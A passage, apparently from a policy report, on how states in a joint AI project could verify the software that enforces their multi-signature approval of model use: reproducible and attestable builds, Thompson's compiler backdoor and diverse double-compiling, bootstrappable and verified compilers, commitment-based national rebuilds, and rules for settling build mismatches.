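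The latest available stress-test counts for Debian 14 come from Reproducible Builds, and the latest available counts for rebuilds of shipped packages come from It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. In the table, amd64 means ordinary Intel and AMD processors, and arm64 means processors based on designs from the British company Arm. Architecture-independent packages, such as fonts and many scripts, work on any processor.

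| Test | Date in 2026 | Reproducible | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test, amd64 | 24 June | 36,485 (95.4%) | 1,256 |
| Stress test, arm64 | 31 May | 35,646 (95.1%) | 1,156 |
| Rebuild of shipped packages, architecture-independent | 11 May | 23,731 (98.3%) | 414 |

In the stress tests, most of the remaining packages failed to build at all. Debian 13, the stable release, did slightly better in April, when 96.9% of its packages were reproducible on amd64, according to Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites*. Progress has been slow. Hugenroth and colleagues write that Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image.

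For a joint AI project, these percentages mainly show that the method works on tens of thousands of programs, most of them written without it in mind. The project needs every component of its trusted computing base to be reproducible, because a single exception could hide a back door. This requirement is stricter, but it covers far less code. Members who write a small approval checker from scratch can choose tools that already give identical results and reject any change that breaks the match.

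AI software is less reproducible. Much of it uses Python, whose users download packages from a public index called PyPI. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Reproducible Builds reported in July 2026 that only 15.4% of the rebuilds from one tool and 19.1% from the other matched the published package exactly. Part of the reason is that PyPI has no defined way to do reproducible builds, as longtime Python developer Brett Cannon explains in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026). He thinks one could work without any effort from the people who upload packages.

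Containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs and are common in data centres, do even worse by default. Oreofe Solarin of Case Western Reserve University sampled 2,000 public projects with build instructions for Docker, a popular container system. Only 56% produced a container, and 2.7% of those came out identical without changes to the build set-up. After Solarin adjusted the set-up, 78.7% still didn't match.

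Dietrich and colleagues propose accepting some rebuilt packages that don't exactly match the originals. Their tool applies rules to remove harmless differences. Of the rebuilds made from equivalent source code, it then finds 60.2% and 78.9% equivalent to the originals. This would help a company with thousands of Python packages. It is less suitable for the enforcement software than comparing hashes, which requires no such rules. Each state would have to audit the rules as well as the program, and an attacker could look for a harmful change that the rules treat as harmless.

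A build that matches today may also become impossible to repeat. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Members of a joint project would therefore need to keep their own copies of every library, compiler and tool, since a dispute might concern a binary several years old.

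### Closed code and signatures

The members can rebuild a program only if they have its source code and build tools. Outsiders have neither for much of the code in an AI data centre. Nvidia has published the source of the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, but the firmware on its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, is available only as a binary. So are the main libraries that AI programs use to run on those chips. Intel and AMD can change how their processors carry out instructions by updating the microcode, a layer of code inside the chip. The processors accept only updates signed by the manufacturer, and neither company publishes the source.

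Good design can keep some of this code away from the keys. The approval checker, for example, doesn't need a GPU. But the GPUs have to work on the decrypted model weights, so their firmware is part of the trusted computing base, however small the rest of the software is. The members can compare hashes to confirm that they all received the same firmware file, but a matching hash doesn't show what the file does.

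A group of governments could make access to the source code and build tools a condition of buying the chips. As the largest customer for a new data centre, the group would have some bargaining power. Huawei and Kaspersky have given outsiders enough access to compare source code with binaries. A chip designer has more to lose, however, because firmware can reveal how the hardware works. Hugenroth and colleagues add that a company willing to show its source code may still be unable to share its compiler, for instance because of licensing terms.

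A manufacturer often puts its digital signature inside the firmware file. Even when everything else is open, a state that rebuilds the firmware cannot reproduce the signature, because it doesn't have the manufacturer's private key.

Some signature schemes also use a fresh random number every time, so even the manufacturer would get a different file on a second attempt. Making that number predictable would be a serious mistake. In ECDSA, a common scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and the signer calculates the second as

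s = (h + r × d) / k,

where h is the hash of the file, d is the private key, k is the random number, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Everyone can see r, s and h. Anyone who also knows k can rearrange the equation and find the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r.

There are safe ways to calculate k from the private key and the file instead of choosing it at random. The manufacturer can then reproduce the signature, but the member states still can't because they don't have the key.

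The solution is for the manufacturer to build the firmware without a signature first. The member states then build the same unsigned file and compare hashes. Once the hashes match, the manufacturer signs the file and publishes the signature separately. If the chip accepts only a file with the signature inside, each state can insert the published signature into its own copy and check that the result is identical to the official file. F-Droid uses this technique for Android apps. The states never need the private key, and the manufacturer cannot secretly make other changes when it adds the signature.

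Signatures deep inside a file take more work. Hugenroth and colleagues give the example of smartphone firmware that contains a signed boot loader, the program that starts the phone. The inner signature affects everything the build produces after it. The states could rebuild the boot loader, check it against the signed version, and then use the signed version as a fixed input for the next stage. Another option is to replace inner signatures with hashes. A Linux kernel build can create a temporary key to sign its modules, the add-on parts that the kernel loads as it runs. A new key for each build makes each binary different. Developers have proposed that the kernel instead carry a list of its modules' hashes, which would need no key.

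### Letting hardware vouch for the build

If none of these remedies works for a build, or its owner won't share the source code widely, the members could use an attestable build. Hugenroth and colleagues developed this approach, in which the hardware certifies which source code went into a build and which binary came out. The build runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer meant to protect a program and its data from the machine's owner.

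The operator starts a new virtual machine inside the TEE from a public disk image, so anyone can calculate the image's hash in advance. A small supervising program in the virtual machine receives the hash of the source code and stores it before any build instructions run. It accepts this hash only once. Build instructions can contain arbitrary code that might replace the stored hash, so the build runs in a sandbox that cuts it off from the supervising program. When the build ends, the supervising program requests a hardware-signed certificate that lists the hashes of the disk image, the source code and the finished binary. A state that receives the binary checks the signature and compares the hashes, which takes moments and requires no compiler.

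The prototype uses Amazon's cloud computers. It adds 42 seconds at the start, mostly to load and start the virtual machine, and builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. These delays hardly matter for software that a joint project might update a few times a year. Hugenroth and colleagues used the prototype to build the Linux kernel and the large compiler Clang without having to change their source code. They also built five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible.

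Attestable builds could also help with closed firmware. Auditors could read the source code at the manufacturer's office and record its hash, and the certificate would later show that the official binary was built from the same source. Arko and Asad describe a similar system, Kettle, in a 2026 paper. Kettle can receive source code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the machine's operator never sees the code.

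An attestable build requires the members to trust the company that makes the TEE. A state that rebuilds a program at home relies on its own computer and on its build tools, which an attacker may also have compromised. With an attestable build, it relies on the hardware maker to keep the signing keys safe, sign only true certificates and leave no flaw that lets the operator interfere with the build. A dishonest maker, or one coerced by its government, could falsely certify that a binary with a back door came from the audited source code. Other states couldn't expose the lie by repeating the build unless it was reproducible. If the same company also makes the chips that later report what the data centre is running, it could defeat both checks.

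Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating a build on TEEs from three makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all three certify the same binary, a state can rely on it as long as at least one of them is trustworthy, and the state doesn't need to know which. But three builds give the same binary only if the build is reproducible, so this safeguard doesn't work for programs whose builds aren't, which are the ones that most need an attestable build. It is also weaker if one government can put pressure on several of the makers, and both Intel and AMD are American.

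A newer method needs no trusted chip. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden run the compiler inside a virtual machine that produces a mathematical proof along with the binary. The proof shows that a particular compiler turned a particular source file into that binary, and anyone can check it on any computer. Producing the proof takes far more computing than an ordinary compilation, so the method is impractical for a GPU driver with millions of lines of code, but it might be practical for an approval checker that the members keep small.

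## Checking the compiler and the other build tools

If nine member states all used the same compromised compiler, each could rebuild the approval checker in its own country, get the same hash and still have a program with a back door. An attestable build has the same weakness, because its certificate shows which compiler ran but not whether that compiler was compromised.

### A flaw that no source file contains

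*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how to make a compiler that inserts a backdoor into programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, even when their source code is clean. This works because many compilers are written in the language they compile, so each version compiles the next.

Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want the C compiler to accept the code \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. The new binary accepts \v, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. Every later binary still contains the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

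A back door can persist in the same way. Thompson added two passages to the C compiler's source code. When the compiler compiled the Unix login program, the first passage made the program accept a password of Thompson's choosing. When the compiler compiled its own source code, the second inserted both passages into the new binary. Thompson compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both passages from the source code. After that, anyone who compiled the clean source code with it got a compromised compiler. In a joint AI project, the first passage could change the approval checker's threshold from six to five.

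Thompson tried the compiler on other Unix programmers. A bug in his code made the binary grow by one byte each time they recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, but they may never have learned what they had found. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts the episode and warns against expecting future attackers to make such a mistake.

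Attackers have also used simpler versions of this attack. In 2015, app developers downloaded a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools. By one estimate, the tampered copy added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps. It didn't copy itself into new compilers, but reading an app's source code would not have exposed the malicious code.

### Diverse double-compiling

In a short online post in 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect Thompson's attack. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) worked out the details, proved that the method works under stated conditions, and tested it. The method needs a second compiler, T, that is independent of the suspect compiler, A.

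1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, stage 1, is a working version of A.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A's original binary, bit for bit.

The method works even though two different compilers normally produce different binaries from the same source code. T may use different machine instructions from A, so stage 1 can look nothing like the original. But stage 1 follows A's source code, so it generates the same instructions A would.

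| Binary | What it does | Whose style its instructions follow |
|---|---|---|
| A's original binary, if honest | Compiles as A's source code prescribes | A's |
| Stage 1 | Compiles as A's source code prescribes | T's |
| Stage 2 | Compiles as A's source code prescribes | A's |

If the original contains Thompson's back door, it has instructions that aren't in A's source code. T doesn't add them, so stage 2 lacks them and doesn't match the original. These steps assume that A's makers compiled it with itself. If they used a different compiler, such as an older version of A, the states compile that compiler's source code in the first step instead of A's.

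Wheeler used theorem-proving software to show that a match means A's binary corresponds to its source code, provided that certain conditions hold:

- A is deterministic, so it gives the same output whenever it has the same input. T doesn't have to be.
- The states have the exact source code, libraries and settings that A's makers used.
- T can compile that source code and interprets it as A's authors intended.
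- T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files don't share A's flaw. T can be slow, and can even contain other back doors, as long as they don't affect this test.

The joint audit has to cover the compiler as well, because A's source code could contain malicious code even if the results match. A mismatch shows only that at least one condition failed, and finding out which one can take a long time.

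In Wheeler's first test, on a small C compiler called tcc, the binaries didn't match. One cause was that tcc stored a ten-byte number in twelve bytes without setting the last two. Another was a bug that made it generate longer instructions than necessary. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the binaries matched. The second test used a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately compromised using Thompson's method. It could reproduce itself from clean source code, so it passed the usual self-compilation test, but it failed Wheeler's test. The differences between the binaries included code that looked for a login program.

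The most demanding test was on GCC, the standard compiler in most Linux distributions, with Intel's C compiler as T. Wheeler chose an old version, GCC 3.0.4, because Intel's compiler stopped with errors on several newer ones. The first attempts failed. GCC's build wrote the name of the working folder into the binary, so both builds had to use the same name. The build also reused an old copy of one library instead of recompiling it, which took a lot of work to discover. After Wheeler corrected the procedure, the binaries matched exactly.

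This test did not cover the linker, the operating system, or the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code. Any of these could carry the same attack. Wheeler proposes treating them as parts of the compiler and testing them too, which requires their source code and more work.

### A second compiler from each state

A single test requires the member states to trust T instead of A. They can do better if each supplies its own T. The nine versions of stage 1 will all differ, but the nine versions of stage 2 should be identical to each other and to A's original binary. A back door in A will cause a mismatch unless all nine second compilers add exactly the same back door.

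Suppose the host state has planted a back door in A and in its own second compiler, and has a 50% chance of getting it into each of the other eight. If those chances are independent, the probability that the back door escapes detection is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. The chances won't be independent if several states supply versions of the same compiler. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler, tested it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. They got the same binary every time, but Wheeler thinks the result adds only limited confidence because the systems had so much in common.

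The attacker also has to act first, because a state can choose its second compiler after the host has delivered A. The state can also take one from an archive that is older than A and unlikely to contain a trap for it, or write one and keep it secret. But the other members would have little reason to believe a mismatch they couldn't reproduce, so a state with a secret compiler would have to hand it over to convince them.

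Writing a second compiler is easier than it sounds, because T has to compile only one program and can do so slowly. The difficulty depends mostly on A. Since 2013, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, which few teams could write from scratch because C++ is a much larger language than C. The members would do better to choose an official compiler written in a small, standardised part of C. The programs it compiles might run more slowly, but the members' software only has to count nine signatures, so it doesn't need to be fast.

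The states would have to test every new version of the official compiler before using it. Wheeler describes an attack in which someone hides a self-copying back door in the source code of version 2 and removes it from the source code of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the back door is still in version 3's binary, and auditors who read only the source code of versions 1 and 3 will find nothing.

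### Building every tool from a few hundred bytes

A bootstrappable build starts from a seed small enough for a person to read, instead of a ready-made compiler, and compiles every later tool from source code. A Linux distribution usually starts from existing binaries, including a compiler, and uses them to build everything else. According to the manual of Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, those binaries total about 250 megabytes and are "next to impossible" to inspect.

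*The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) announced that Guix developers had connected more than 22,000 packages to a seed of 357 bytes. The seed is a program called hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. For example, it turns the characters 58 into the byte that tells an Intel-type processor to take a value off the stack, a temporary store in memory. The source code of hex0 is itself a list of such pairs, with a comment beside each instruction. The whole program is 714 digits, which fit on one page, so an expert in each state could check them against the processor's manual.

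Hex0 builds a slightly better tool, which builds the next. The early tools let programmers use labels instead of working out every memory address by hand. Several steps later, the tools build M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, whose core is about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes builds tcc, and tcc builds a 2001 version of GCC, which is used to build newer versions.

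A state doesn't have to trust an existing tool to convert the seed's digits into bytes. In *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, Frans Faase converted them with a program written in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, and got the same file. The nine states could each use a different method and compare the hashes of their results.

The seed may be smaller now. The documentation for *stage0-posix*, the collection of early tools that Guix uses, gives a size of 256 bytes. *Reviewing live-bootstrap* (Faase, 2025) gives 280 bytes for live-bootstrap, a related project that builds a complete operating system. Few distributions start from a seed this small. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025), one developer could name only Guix and live-bootstrap, and another added that Gentoo isn't hard to build from live-bootstrap.

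The seed also needs something to run it. As of 2023, Guix ran it on an existing Linux kernel and controlled the early builds with a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, some 70,000 times the size of the seed. Live-bootstrap can start on a machine with no operating system by using a tiny kernel written in hex0, in which case it depends on the machine's firmware but not on a precompiled kernel.

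Even with a small seed, the review can be large, because a back door could be in the source code of any later stage. Faase spent two years studying the early stages of live-bootstrap and writing documentation for other reviewers. Reproducible Builds (2025) relayed a GNU Mes developer's reminder that the chain still passes through old software, including GCC 2.95.3 and a C library of similar age. Their age is an advantage because nobody in 2001 could have planted a trap for an approval checker that didn't exist yet. This holds only for authentic copies, so the states should compare copies from several archives and read any recent patches.

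The Guix chain worked only on Intel-type processors in 2023. Extending it to RISC-V, an open processor design, was difficult because the old GCC doesn't support RISC-V and the first official version that does needs a C++ compiler. A joint project that wanted to use other processors would have to do similar work itself or build the software for those processors on Intel-type machines.

The two methods work well together. A compiler built from the seed is a good choice for T because people can read its history.

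### Compilers with proofs

A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that it translates programs correctly. The best known is CompCert, which compiles most of the C language. Xavier Leroy and colleagues used the proof software Coq to show that the assembly code CompCert produces behaves as the C source code prescribes. The proof applies only to programs whose behaviour the C standard defines, so it doesn't cover a program that writes past the end of its memory, for example.

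CompCert's proof stops at assembly code, so an ordinary assembler and linker still have to produce the final binary. A compiler for the language OCaml turns CompCert's own source code into a binary. The proof covers only that source code, so if the OCaml compiler contains Thompson's back door, the CompCert binary may contain one too. A state would therefore have to check the OCaml compiler before relying on CompCert.

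CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, comes closer to closing this gap. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof software, so their proof also covers the compiler's machine code. But the members would have to write the enforcement software in CakeML's language, which fewer programmers know than C.

The states could also do without a trusted compiler by proving that a single compilation was correct, as the seL4 developers do for their kernel. This is usually easier than proving a compiler correct for every program. It may be the best use of the states' effort for a small approval checker that rarely changes, although they would need to adapt the existing tools to new code.

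### The processor and the cost

Every check in this section runs on a processor, and Thompson warned that a well-placed flaw in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect. A compromised processor could alter the compiler as it runs, or return a false result when a state compares two files. The states can reduce this risk by running the checks on different kinds of processor, because a compiler can run on one kind and produce code for another. One state might use an Intel machine, another an Arm machine, and a third a computer built before the project began.

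A state that distrusts all of these could build its own computer. Gabriel Somlo made one that runs Linux on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner configures after buying it. In 2020 it ran at about 65 megahertz, which is far slower than an ordinary laptop but acceptable for testing a compiler once a year. FPGAs can contain back doors too, although their makers know less about what each chip will do. The members can't use their own computers this way in the data centre, because the job has to run on the chips installed there.

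The main burden is the skilled labour needed to maintain each second compiler, find the innocent cause of each mismatch, and repeat the work for every new version. Wheeler expects that few organisations will want to do this, and suggests that government agencies or other trusted bodies run the tests and publish the hashes. In the joint project, each state could maintain one second compiler and give the others a copy, so that even a small member could run all nine tests at home.

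The members could also save work by keeping the same official compiler for years. They would then have to accept its known bugs and make sure that none affects the enforcement software.

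## Independent national rebuilds and what to do when they differ

Once the members trust the source code and the build tools, each can compile the enforcement software in its own country and compare the resulting binary's hash with the others'. If all the hashes match, nobody has tampered with the official binary, unless the same tampering reached every build. The comparison needs firm rules because a state might copy another's hash to save work, and builds sometimes differ even without tampering.

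### A rebuild procedure for nine states

The members could proceed as follows:

1. **Deliver.** Every state receives the source code, the auditors' signatures on its hash, and a build recipe that lists the exact version and hash of every tool.
2. **Build.** Each state compiles the program on its own machines, without an internet connection. The official builder, meaning the company or agency that makes the copy for the data centre, does the same and keeps its binary to itself for now.
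3. **Commit.** Each of the ten builders sends the others a commitment, which is a hash that fixes its result without showing it.
4. **Reveal.** When all ten commitments have arrived, the builders disclose their results, and everyone checks them against the commitments.
5. **Sign.** Each state signs a statement that gives the hashes of the source code, the recipe and the binary it got, even if its binary differs from the others. The members enter these statements in a public log.

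Without the commitments, a state could wait for Canada's hash and report the same one without building anything. If several states did this, nine signatures might stand for only two or three real builds, and an attacker would need to corrupt only those. The official builder also has to hold back its binary, because a state that had the file could hash it instead of doing its own build.

A builder calculates its commitment as

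c = H(name, b, r),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, b is the hash of the binary, and r is a large random number that the builder keeps secret until the reveal. Without r, Japan could put Canada's name and its own result into the formula and see whether Canada had got the same binary. Without the name, Japan could send in Canada's commitment as its own and later repeat whatever Canada revealed.

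A state that regrets its result can refuse to reveal it but can't change it, so the members should treat a refusal as a mismatch. Commitments don't stop two friendly states from sharing one build in private, so the members could let observers attend a few randomly chosen national builds each year.

### Rebuilders at work today

Debian's rebuilds of shipped packages use rebuilderd, a server program that monitors a distribution's official archive and tries to reproduce each package in it. The best-known installation is the website reproduce.debian.net. In November 2024, about a month into the effort, fewer than 30% of packages matched (Levsen 2024, *Reproducible Builds*). By May 2026, 97.2% matched for Debian 14 on ordinary Intel and AMD processors, with 512 source packages still failing (Levsen 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

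Levsen, who works on the site, counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked the audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him, and urged them to set up more installations.

Bitcoin Core, the most widely used program for running a computer in the Bitcoin network, comes closer to the nine-member procedure. Its users have money at stake and little reason to trust whoever compiles it. For each release, volunteers build the program from source, and each publishes a signed list of hashes in a shared repository. The builders first compare unsigned files and then attach the signatures that Windows and macOS check for. Anyone may take part, and Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue* puts the number of independent builders in the dozens.

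Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* describes taking part in the release of version 31.0 in April 2026. The build takes four to eight hours on an eight-core machine. When a builder submits a list of hashes, a program automatically posts a table that compares it with all the earlier lists and marks any mismatch. A person then approves the submission. Since the earlier lists are public, a late builder could copy one, and the table would show a perfect match. Bitcoin Core has enough builders to tolerate some copying, but in a project with only nine, each copied list would weaken the check much more.

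Users of both systems can decide whose results count. Bitcoin Core's *verify binaries* tells them to look through the list of regular builders and choose which keys to trust. For Debian, kpcyrd (2025), in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, announced an experimental tool that installs a package only if enough of the user's chosen rebuilders confirm it. According to the tool's manual, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, this approach assumes that no group of rebuilders large enough to meet the threshold will collude. The tool also has a list of packages to "blindly trust", because some important ones, such as the Linux kernel, don't reproduce yet. A joint AI project could not allow such a list for anything in its trusted computing base.

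Independent rebuilds have begun to involve governments. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in June that DevGuard, a German software security project, builds its containers once on Microsoft's GitHub and again on servers under a German government address, then compares the hashes. An attacker would have to tamper with both builds in the same way to escape notice.

### Finding the difference and its cause

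A hash mismatch doesn't show where two binaries differ or by how much, so the states would use diffoscope, the tool that unpacks files layer by layer and compares them. When it reaches machine code, it uses a disassembler, a program that turns the code back into readable instructions, and prints the lines that differ. If someone had lowered the approval checker's threshold, diffoscope's output might show one instruction that compares the number of approvals with 6 in one file and with 5 in the other.

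Innocent differences can be just as small. In July 2025, copies of the Windows version of Bitcoin Core built on Intel-type and Arm processors differed by a single instruction. A developer traced the difference to one line of a source file and rewrote the code that used it. The hashes then matched, but the developer could not say why the change worked (achow101, 2025, *Resolve guix non-determinism with emplace_back instead of push_back*). Volunteers can accept that, but rival governments would probably want a full explanation, since a back door may also consist of a single instruction.

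The pattern of matches often suggests the cause before anyone opens the files.

| Cause | Typical pattern | How the members can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | States split by processor type, build date or some setting | Change one condition at a time until the hashes match |
| Wrong inputs | One state differs, and so do the hashes of its source code or tools | Compare the inputs in the signed statements, then rebuild with the right ones |
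| Compromised national builder | One state differs, and its binary contains code that nobody else's has | Build from the same inputs on a clean machine, where the extra code disappears |
| Tampered official binary | The national builds match each other but not the official one | Ask the official builder to repeat its build in front of observers |
| False report | One state differs | Ask for the binary and try to repeat the build, which fails |

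Wrong inputs usually result from human error. During a trial release of Bitcoin Core 22.0, one person's signed list differed from the others. The Bitcoin Core developers found that this person had attached the Windows and macOS signatures before the project had marked which set belonged to the release. willcl-ark (2025), in *guix*, proposed a warning after another builder's machine was found to have its own value for SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, the setting meant to make dates identical. The nine members could prevent many such errors with a script that checks the hashes of all inputs before the build starts.

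Builds of the same source code can also stop matching over time. Developers found that new builds of Bitcoin Core 0.20.1 no longer matched the published binary. The compiler had calculated an identifier partly from debugging information and put it into the program, and a later step then removed the debugging information. Newer builds produced different debugging information and therefore a different identifier, according to Bitcoin Core's *Reproducibility issue with 0.20.1 for x86_64-linux-gnu*.

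After two servers disagreed about the text-search program grep, Debian and Arch developers discussed whether mismatches that appear after release matter. One of them, kpcyrd, argued that users who waited for two confirmations at release are still safe, and that a later mismatch matters only if someone has to prove the original match to an auditor. That may well be necessary in a joint AI project. cen (2026), in *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch but do we have a bigger issue?*, suggested repeating the comparison regularly and flagging every package on which rebuilders disagree. The nine states could rebuild the current version every few months, while the people who know how to fix a mismatch still work on the project.

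A false report is harder to distinguish from a compromised machine. A state cannot invent a hash and then find a file that matches it, but it can change one byte of a good binary and commit to the hash of the altered file. If the other states can't reproduce that file, the reporting state may be lying, or malware on its build machine may have changed the byte without its knowledge.

### How Google's Play Store broke Signal's match

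A mismatch can also arise after everyone has built the program correctly. The Android version of Signal, a private messaging app, has been reproducible since March 2016 (moxie0, 2016, *Reproducible Signal builds for Android*). Users, most of whom get the app from Google's Play Store, can compile the source code and compare the result with the app on their phones.

In October 2025, Reproducible Builds relayed a report from the Signal developer Greyson Parrelli that changes in the Play Store had broken the match. The store now added some attributes to files for languages and other resources, so the app on a user's phone was no longer the file that Signal had built. Parrelli didn't find the additions surprising, given how the store packages apps for different phones.

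Signal's comparison script already skipped a few expected differences, such as signing information. Skipping the altered files would have let an attacker hide changes in them, so the script would have to check whether each difference was harmless. Parrelli was reluctant to add this check because the script was short and very readable, but saw no other reasonable option.

The joint project doesn't need an app store, because the official builder can send the data centre the exact file that the states hashed, and the updater can refuse any other file. If a supplier insists on repackaging the software, the members should include the repackaging in the build recipe and hash the repackaged file.

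### How often honest builds raise an alarm

Suppose each of the nine national builds has a 2% chance of a harmless mismatch, independent of the others. About 17% of releases (1 − 0.98⁹) would then show at least one mismatch even if nobody had cheated. With four releases a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year would be about 52% (1 − 0.98³⁶).

The 2% is only an illustration. It is close to the share of Debian 14's packages that failed to reproduce in Reproducible Builds' stress tests in October 2025, but that figure counts packages, most of which either match every time or never do. A small program that the members designed for reproducibility should fail much less often. The states' chances of a mismatch are also not fully independent. In the Bitcoin Core case of July 2025, every state with an Arm machine would have differed from every state with an Intel machine.

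False alarms make real ones less convincing. Suppose that one release in a thousand contains tampering and that the rebuilds always catch it. If each build has a 2% chance of a harmless mismatch, the members would investigate about 166 false alarms for every real attack, and they would probably stop looking carefully after the first few dozen. Cutting the chance to 0.1% per build would reduce the false alarms to about nine.

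Developers at a 2025 meeting on software tampering ran into this problem with Debian, where too many packages, including the Linux kernel and the compiler GCC, failed to reproduce reliably for a mismatch to arouse suspicion. According to Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, they thought an alarm should probably sound only when a package that used to match still builds successfully but no longer matches. The nine members could establish a record of matches by rebuilding harmless test versions until every state matched several times in a row, and only then treat a mismatch as serious.

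Participants at the same meeting discussed setting up a copy of Debian's build system and deliberately tampering with it to see whether anyone would notice. A joint project could run similar drills. A small team might slip a harmless change into the official binary of a test release, and the members would learn how long the nine states took to find it.

### Rules for releasing a version

A match shows only what the official binary contains, and the members still have to vote on whether to install it. Before voting, they need a rule for how many national builds must match. In the table, a match means a state got the same hash as the official builder.

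| Rule | What one state can block | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must match | Every release, by reporting a different hash or no hash at all | A tampered binary, if all nine builds contain the same tampering or the affected states lie |
| Six must match | Nothing, since blocking takes four states | A tampered binary, if six states are compromised, copy or lie, even when the other three object |
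| Any mismatch halts the release | Every release, but only by reporting a different hash | A tampered binary, if the states that would have noticed it don't report |

Reproducible Builds' *User policies*, notes from a workshop on the same question for ordinary software, advises against requiring every rebuilder to agree, because losing one would then stop all updates. It suggests requiring about half by default, and points out that two different binaries can't both pass if the threshold is above half. With nine states, a threshold of five would be enough to prevent this. The notes also propose that a rebuilder whose own two builds differ should publish both results, with the later one cancelling the earlier.

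Requiring only six of the nine states' rebuilds to match would keep the project running. If each state has an independent 2% chance of a harmless mismatch, fewer than six will match in only about one release in 54,000. But this rule loses the main benefit of independent rebuilds, which is that one honest state with a clean compiler can expose a back door that the other eight have missed. The members could install the binary immediately and never investigate that state's objection.

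The members could combine two of the rules. A release would need six matching rebuilds, and any mismatch would pause it for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. The objecting state would have two days to hand over its evidence, or the release would go ahead. If other states reproduced the objector's result, the pause would last until someone explained the difference. An objection without evidence would therefore delay a release by two days at most. The old version keeps running during a pause, which is only inconvenient if the new one adds a feature but is dangerous if it repairs a flaw.

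### Settling a dispute

A member that reports a mismatch should have to give the other members everything they need to reproduce it. Otherwise, they can neither inspect the claim nor rule it out.

1. The objector hands over its binary, its build log and a complete copy of its build environment, normally the disk image of a virtual machine. The others check that the binary has the hash the objector revealed.
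2. The official builder hands over the same things. Without this duty, a host that had tampered with the official binary could leave all the work to its accuser.
3. Several states run diffoscope on the two binaries and publish the reports.
4. At least two other states, one of them chosen by the objector, rebuild the program in both environments.
5. If both binaries can be repeated, the states change one difference between the environments at a time until they find the cause. If only one can, observers visit the builder of the other and watch it try again.
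6. The members record the cause, correct the recipe or the source code, and have all ten builders start again.

A state that only wanted to cause delay could deliberately build the software with a strange setting, and others could reproduce its result. But they would quickly see that its environment departed from the recipe, which would settle the dispute.

The procedure can stall if only one state owns a certain type of machine. Bitcoin Core's *guix* (2024), a public discussion among developers, describes a builder whose Linux and macOS files differed from everyone else's. The builder used a PowerPC processor, which few people own. Another developer offered to look for the difference but had no such machine, so the builder uploaded the binaries for others to examine. The nine members should agree in advance on a few processor types, each owned by at least three states, and accept objections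 only from builds on those types.

States may hesitate to hand over a build environment that reveals how they protect their own networks. They can avoid this by building in a plain virtual machine that contains only what the recipe lists. If the build from the plain machine matches and the build from the state's usual machine does not, the cause is probably in the usual machine, and the state can investigate it in private.

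Even a thorough investigation may not show whether error or malice caused a mismatch. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises this problem in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, citing the overconfident judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Cankaya wants every investigation to establish which of the two was the cause, but lists how to design such a procedure as an open question.

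The steps above can usually trace a difference between builds to a source file, a tool or a particular machine, but they can't show what anyone intended. If the official binary contains an extra instruction and the official builder blames an intruder, the other states may never learn whether the intruder existed. Intruders did compromise SolarWinds's build server, but a dishonest company could have given the same explanation.

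The members can make most decisions without determining whether a difference was deliberate. They can reject any binary that nobody can reproduce, and require its builder to replace the machine it used and let observers watch the next build. No state has to accuse another to apply these rules, so a government that has made an honest mistake has less reason to hide it.

Repeated mismatches are stronger evidence of intent than a single one. If each of a state's builds has a 2% chance of a harmless mismatch, the chance of three or more in ten releases is less than one in a thousand, assuming they don't share a cause such as a fault in the state's build machine. The members could agree that a state with such a record must accept an inspection before its objections can pause another release. They should inspect before they punish, because a host that wanted to silence a vigilant member could break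 into that member's build machine and cause repeated false alarms.

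## Transparency logs that show every state the same version

Even after nine states have rebuilt a binary and agreed on its hash, somebody could send the data centre a different binary with a valid signature. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, warn that governments might coerce or bribe software vendors into signing compromised updates and sending them only to chosen users. The victim has no reason to be suspicious because the signature is genuine, and nobody else sees the file.

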